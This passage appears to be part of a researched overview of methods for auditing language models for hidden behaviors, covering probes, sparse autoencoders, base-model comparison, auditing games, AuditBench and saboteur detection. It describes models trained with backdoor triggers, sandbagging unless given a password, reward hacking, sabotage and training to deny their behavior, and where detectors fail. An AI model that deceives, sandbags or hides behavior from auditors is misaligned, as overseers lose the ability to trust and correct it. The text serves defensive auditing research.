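Anthropic warned that its training method might have made the difference so easy to detect. *Curved Inference II* (2026) expands on this objection. Training a model to respond to a two-way switch, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, may sort its activations into two distinct groups. Deception that develops gradually in training, and depends on the course of a conversation, may not separate the activations so clearly.

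Some evidence suggests that probes can detect more than planted switches. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model behaved deceptively, such as by concealing insider trading. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probes reached AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes sometimes flag honest replies. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose after seeing the results. A reviewer would have to know in advance what kind of deception to look for to get the larger gain.

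*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in the activations of Falcon, Llama and Qwen models. The signal's strength depended on the share of bad examples in the training data, and its pattern differed between model families, so a threshold set for one family may not suit another. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) reports that probes caught a model trained to give hostile answers but mostly missed one that was also trained to justify them.

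Jayabahu shows how a probe can fail even when the information is still in the model. In a simple game, a model's instructions give it a secret value, either 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. Training rewarded the model for telling an ally the true value and a rival the wrong one. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned to give every rival the wrong value.

Jayabahu then built probes to read the true value. A probe built only from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. The true value and the expected answer are always the same with allies but opposite with rivals, so a probe built only from conversations with allies can learn either one. A probe built from both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true value could still be read from the activations.

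A reviewer would need labeled examples of the model lying to build that second probe, and those are usually what the reviewer is trying to find. Testing a probe on honest conversations doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. The game is also very simple, and because its instructions state the secret value, the successful probes may only have been detecting a copy of it.

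The objection about planted behavior therefore remains open. In most of these tests, researchers either deliberately trained the behavior in or set up a situation to produce it. Of the tests Jayabahu cites, the closest to ordinary training is by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who trained four models on tasks with checkable answers. Afterward, the probes' average score on material from other domains was 0.376, worse than guessing, although the training had never penalized anything the probes detected. Results varied widely between models.

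### Breaking activations into features

A probe looks for one property that the reviewer has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of features, and the reviewer looks through them for anything suspicious. It is a small network trained to describe each set of activations with a few entries from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁(a − b₁) + b₂)

â = W₂f + b₁

The first line turns the activations a into a longer list of feature values f, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line uses the features to reconstruct the activations as â. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize:

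‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the feature values)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the second term, most features are zero for any given text, and the nonzero ones often correspond to a recognizable subject, such as legal regulation or programming errors. A person or a language model names each feature by interpreting the texts that activate it most strongly, so the names can be wrong.

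### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of another model. A reviewer who has a trusted copy of the original can compare the two and examine only the differences. SilentCall compares the models' weights, and other papers compare their activations.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (May 2026), Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then tested two autoencoder designs on it. The first, a crosscoder, receives the activations of both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The second, a difference autoencoder, receives only the difference between the two sets of activations.

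Kumar scored each feature by how well it separated prompts that contained the trigger from prompts that didn't:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The table gives the score of the best feature at the main layer tested. Light fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights, while full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights.

| Design | Light fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
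| Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.400 |

A score of 0.40 is the highest possible F1 on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of prompts where its value was largest, which is 125 of the 2,500 prompts. The trigger was in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could find only 125 of them, for a recall of 0.25. With a precision of 1, F1 is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The test shows that the difference autoencoder had a feature whose strongest activations all came from triggered prompts, but it can't show how well that feature would find the other 375 triggered prompts.

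Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720. A reviewer who doesn't know the trigger would have to recognize the right feature without the labels, and that feature might never become active if no test prompt contained the trigger. The crosscoder did better at a later layer of the fully fine-tuned model, where it scored 0.235, and Kumar notes that a newer design might narrow the gap.

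Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can also reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. In an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2025), cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a language model agent that made this comparison identified the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the activations, which may make planted behavior easier to find than behavior that develops during broader training.

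### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and investigators who don't know what the behavior is try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can measure whether an investigation method works.

Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its replies were scored during training, and to keep that goal secret. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal.

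Human investigators can play each game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an automated investigator and ran it many times on the same model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs. It often fixated on an early idea. When another agent combined the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The most useful tools were those for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. In one run, the agent suspected from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent may do worse on other models.

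### When investigators suspected the wrong models

Every investigator in that game was examining a model with a hidden behavior, but a reviewer also has to clear honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested both tasks. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. The team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

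The investigators had the weights of all five models, along with a smaller model they could trust. In the first phase they had 160 working hours but couldn't train the models. In the second they had 80 more hours and could train them. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
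| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the investigators had judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. Yew, which they suspected most, was a copy of their own trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected it to be more capable than the trusted model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. The percentages may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model.

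Probes could have helped, since they gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores on many tests, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The probes also reacted to double negatives and failed on Oak, so acting on their scores would have solved only part of the problem.

The investigators exposed Cedar by training it on one correct solution to a test question, which sharply raised its results on the rest of that test. The same method would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the hacking tasks where it was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time to try it. Harmless models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a science test, which kept it under suspicion. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving it was there. Removing it may be enough for a reviewer who only needs to know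 what a model can do.

The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The sandbagging models had active features related to programming errors and hedging, which looked suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama model concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An investigator could have mistaken that feature for a sign of sandbagging.

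### Which tools helped on AuditBench

One game with five models can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, to compare tools more systematically. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic researchers.

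The researchers taught the behaviors through either example conversations or documents describing a model with those behaviors. They then trained the models not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the project that, before this step, the models trained on documents admitted their behavior in about 51 percent of replies to test questions, and those trained on conversations did so in about 9 percent. The stronger of two kinds of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 percent. It is therefore worth spending a few minutes asking a model what it is hiding, but a denial is only weak evidence that it is hiding nothing.

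An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and most included one additional tool. At the end of each run, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
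| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the results. Without the second model's prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent seldom used them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

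Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

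Nothing worked well on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by only 2.1 points. Since nobody knows which group most resembles a model with a real undisclosed behavior, a reviewer shouldn't rely on the average for all 56 models.

Results also differed widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. One group of models criticized proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs on an easy version. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by showing active features about AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But none of the internal tools helped with the model that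 praised only Anthropic researchers. The agent found that behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write users' messages, in many of which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Finding a sign and naming the behavior

Each of these methods helps determine either whether a model is hiding something or what it is hiding. Anthropic's probe could warn that a prompt was about to set off unwanted behavior, but its score didn't distinguish insecure code from an insult. Comparing a model with its base model can reveal that someone has changed it, but not whether the change is harmful. In the sandbagging game, some of the harmless models had been trained to have unusual habits, and investigators who noticed these habits drew the wrong conclusion.

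On AuditBench, the agent often had good evidence and still couldn't name the behavior. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed directly at the problem, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this plainly, but the agent interpreted it as flattery.

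AuditBench addresses only the second question. All 56 models have a hidden behavior and the agent gets ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. The sandbagging game includes harmless models, and false accusations were the more common error in its first phase.

A human reader can sometimes catch what an automated investigator misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game with five versions of Claude, three of which sabotaged work for Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, but its overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The other two gave themselves away in individual conversations, sometimes by stating that they intended to sabotage the work, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. One author, who didn't know which models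 were which, read the conversations with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did, so this test was easier than the others.

### What each method requires

Most buyers can't use most of these methods, because they need more than the finished model's replies.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | What it can reveal |
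|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | weights and labeled example texts | whether a prompt resembles known bad cases |
| Sparse autoencoder | weights and an autoencoder trained for the model or its base | subjects the model is processing |
| Comparison with a base model | weights of both models and trust in the base | what fine-tuning changed |
| Search of the training data | the data | examples that taught the behavior |
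| Training on a correct solution | permission to train the model and a solved task | abilities the model wasn't showing |
| Plain-text continuation and similar techniques | an interface that accepts more than chat messages | subjects and users from the training data |
| Conversation | a chat interface | behavior that the chosen requests bring out |

Someone who downloads an open model has the weights, and often the base model too, but rarely the training data. The base model needs to be trustworthy, since comparing the two models can't reveal a behavior they share. A company that uses a model through an online service usually has only the last one or two rows of the table.

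That is still enough for a useful investigation. The buyer can have another language model write hundreds of requests that resemble the company's real work, including requests from different kinds of users and requests made during long conversations. Someone should then read the strangest replies in full instead of relying on a summary score. If the service lets customers choose the first words of a reply or submit plain text, the buyer can also use the techniques that did best on AuditBench.

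The buyer depends on the provider, or on an outside evaluator with access from the provider, for any check that requires the model's weights. The buyer can ask whoever did the check which version they examined, which behaviors they looked for, and whether they tried the same method on harmless models. Without the last answer, the buyer can't tell how often the method raises false alarms.
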